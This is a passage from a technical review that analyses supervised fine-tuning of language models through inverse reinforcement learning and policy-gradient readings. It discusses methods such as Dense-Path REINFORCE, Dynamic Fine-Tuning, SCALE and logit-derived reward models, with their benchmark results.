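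Unlike shaping, the subtraction changes how complete answers compare. If an agent maximises r̂ with a penalty of weight β on its KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, the best probability for an answer is proportional to

π_SFT × (π_SFT/π_ref)^(1/β).

Suppose the two tokens above are the only possible answers and β = 1. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the first answer from 0.3 at the checkpoint to 0.6, and reinforcement learning would continue this change, raising it to 0.84.

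Dense-Path REINFORCE applies this reward as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on demonstrations, keeping the halfway checkpoint and the final model fixed.
2. Let a copy of the final model answer the same prompts, and compute r̂ for each token it writes.
3. For each token, add up r̂ from there to the end of the answer.
4. Adjust the copy's probability of each token in proportion to that sum, then repeat from step 2 with new answers.

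REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method that needs no second network to estimate values. The experiments used 100,000 demonstrations from the Open-Orca collection and four models that had not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o, a larger model, compared the new answers with those of the fine-tuned model, and a tie counted as half a win. The first three result columns give win rates in percent, and MT-Bench is scored from 1 to 10.

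| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | MT-Bench before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 5.74, 6.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 6.83, 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 61.0 | 60.7 | 59.3 | 5.23, 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 58.9 | 66.8 | 5.32, 5.54 |

All 12 win rates were higher than those of SPIN and GSIL, two other methods that learn from demonstrations alone. They were also 0.6 to 14.4 points higher than those of a variant that gave the total reward only at the end of the answer. Li, Vu and colleagues say the token-level rewards improve credit assignment. But the two variants have the same expected gradient, because a token cannot affect earlier rewards. The advantage must therefore come from less noisy training, not from a more accurate reward.

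They also prove that the gain in true reward is at least the gain in r̂ minus 2H times the largest error in any token's reward. This guarantee is weak for long answers. At the experiments' limit of 1,024 tokens, an error of 0.01 could cancel a gain in r̂ of about 20.

### Fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, find a different reward in the same training procedure. A policy gradient averages r(y)∇log π(y) over answers y that the model itself samples. Fine-tuning instead follows ∇log π(y*) for a fixed demonstration y*. One can write this as an average over the model's own samples,

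∇log π(y*) = E[ (1/π(y)) × 1[y = y*] × ∇log π(y) ],

where 1[y = y*] is 1 if the sample matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. Read this way, fine-tuning is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for an exact copy, multiplied by the inverse of the copy's probability.

Wu and colleagues attribute unstable training and poor generalisation to the inverse-probability weight, which is very large when the model assigns the demonstration a low probability. But the model would also rarely sample such a demonstration, and the two effects cancel exactly. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting log-likelihood gradient with respect to the demonstrated token's logit as 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it never exceeds 1. The weight instead makes fine-tuning concentrate on unlikely tokens, which a policy gradient with a reward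 of 1 and no such weight would almost ignore.

The correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each demonstrated token's log-loss by p, the probability the model assigns to that token, and treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient with respect to the token's logit shrinks in size from 0.99 to about 0.01 when p = 0.01, and from 0.5 to 0.25 when p = 0.5. Since p∇log p = ∇p, DFT in effect minimises 1 − p, the probability that a sampled token differs from the demonstrated one. This is the expected 0-1 loss of a classifier that samples its labels from its predicted distribution.

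Wu and colleagues trained language models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. They also used other training data to test code generation and factual question answering. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Before training | Fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |
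| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| Code (HumanEval), Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.2 | 54.9 | 67.7 |
| Facts (Natural Questions) | 31.24 | 36.62 | 30.14 |

The last row shows the drawback of ignoring unlikely tokens. The model assigns low probability to facts that are new to it, so it hardly learns them under DFT. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern across 27 benchmarks. Losses such as −p did better where the model was already strong, the log-loss did better where the model was weak, and neither was consistently better in between.

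SCALE, a later method by Li, He and colleagues, improved on DFT in mathematics while keeping the log-loss. It first fine-tunes the model as usual and freezes the result. It then learns how strongly to apply the change from fine-tuning at each token, or whether to reverse it, by making the model's predictions less uncertain. On the two Qwen mathematics models, SCALE averaged 37.84 and 43.60 percent, 5.03 and 6.08 points above DFT in the same tests. So a model trained with the log-loss can contain more useful knowledge than its answers show.

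The two readings of fine-tuning are compatible because they use "reward" for different things. In IRL, training produces a reward meant to explain why the demonstrator wrote the answer. In the policy-gradient reading, the reward for copying is fixed in advance and explains nothing about the demonstrator, although its weight changes whenever the model changes.

The readings lead to different advice. IRL needs accurate probabilities, which the log-loss encourages. If demonstrators choose one token 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, the log-loss is lowest when the model does the same, but the DFT objective is best when the model always picks the first. A model trained to that point would no longer show how much the demonstrators preferred one token to the other.

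### Whether the reward adds anything to the policy

Even a language model trained on random strings is soft-optimal for its own log-probabilities, so soft-optimality does not show that fine-tuning has learnt what the demonstrators wanted. Evidence for that must come from another source, such as a task in which using the reward achieves something that the policy could not.

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extracts a reward from a model's logits with the soft inverse Bellman operator and uses it to judge answers. On RM-Bench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers, the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the best of four purpose-trained reward models. The extracted reward did well on chat (84.7 percent) and safety (91.2), but was close to chance on mathematics (56.7), code (53.2) and the hardest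 pairs (49.4). By the cancellation above, the total reward of an answer is its log-probability plus a constant for the prompt, so it ranks answers exactly as the policy does. The results therefore show that a model's probabilities can be used to judge answers well, but not that the reward contains any information beyond those probabilities.

Li, Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own extracted reward, which raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8 percent. They prove that such training improves an upper bound on the model's loss from order H² to order H. Their proof maximises the reward without an entropy bonus, so the optimal policy always gives the single most probable answer. With the bonus, the optimal policy would be the original model. Always giving the most probable answer would make a model that is right 60 percent of the time on some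 question always right, but could make one that is right 40 percent of the time always wrong. Such a gain comes from giving the policy's most probable answers more often, so the natural control is the original model restricted to those answers. Li, Xu and colleagues note that a second round of training would achieve nothing, and that the method could amplify a model's biases.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study training on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. One can fit a policy to the pairs directly, or fit a reward to the pairs and then a policy to the reward. If the candidate rewards are the log-probabilities of the candidate policies, both methods give the same policy, assuming perfect optimisation and an entropy bonus. Fitting a reward first cannot create information and may lose some, but it can still help if the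 reward is simpler than the policy.

In practice, learning a reward first and then using reinforcement learning often helps. Swamy and colleagues find the most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Learning a simple reward then takes less data, and reinforcement learning has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Piot and colleagues found a similar advantage in random MDPs for rewards that depend only on the state. A reward derived from a fine-tuned model lacks this advantage because it is exactly as complex as the policy.

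Comparing a model's probabilities before and after training can reveal knowledge that neither version shows when it writes. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to distinguish Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start) from other routes. The reward was the log-ratio of a route's probability after training to its probability before. It was higher for the correct route in 99.3 percent of new pairs, yet the model could not write any correct routes. If training multiplies a one-in-a-billion probability by e ≈ 2.7, the log-ratio rises by 1, but the model will still almost never produce that answer.

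This model learned from labelled pairs, not demonstrations. Razin and colleagues compared log-ratio rewards with rewards from a separate output layer, using the same models, data and loss. The log-ratio rewards relied more on the particular tokens in an answer and usually did worse on paraphrased or translated answers. They did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

In Dense-Path REINFORCE, too, the extra information seems to come from the second model, the checkpoint. When Li, Vu and colleagues removed it and trained on log π_SFT alone, the resulting model lost to the fine-tuned model in 11 of 12 comparisons and scored lower on MT-Bench for all four models. The bias towards short answers may explain much of this. With the checkpoint, the method kept its advantage on the LIMA prompts both when the two models sampled their answers more cautiously and when they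 sampled less cautiously, which suggests that it does more than favour probable answers. The improvement does not show that r̂ is the demonstrators' reward, since continuing a useful change in the model could produce the same improvement.

A more direct test of whether demonstrators plan whole answers would forbid a word they often use. Suppose they begin half their answers with "the" and half with "my". After "the" they write "cat" 90 percent of the time and "dog" otherwise, and after "my" they write each half the time. Now forbid "cat". A model that picks another token only when it reaches a forbidden one would still begin with "the" half the time. An agent that plans with the log-policy reward would choose between the remaining answers in proportion to their original probabilities, 0.05 for "the dog" and 0.25 for "my dog", so it would begin with "my" five times out of six. If the demonstrators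 did the same, that would be evidence of planning that their original answers alone cannot provide.
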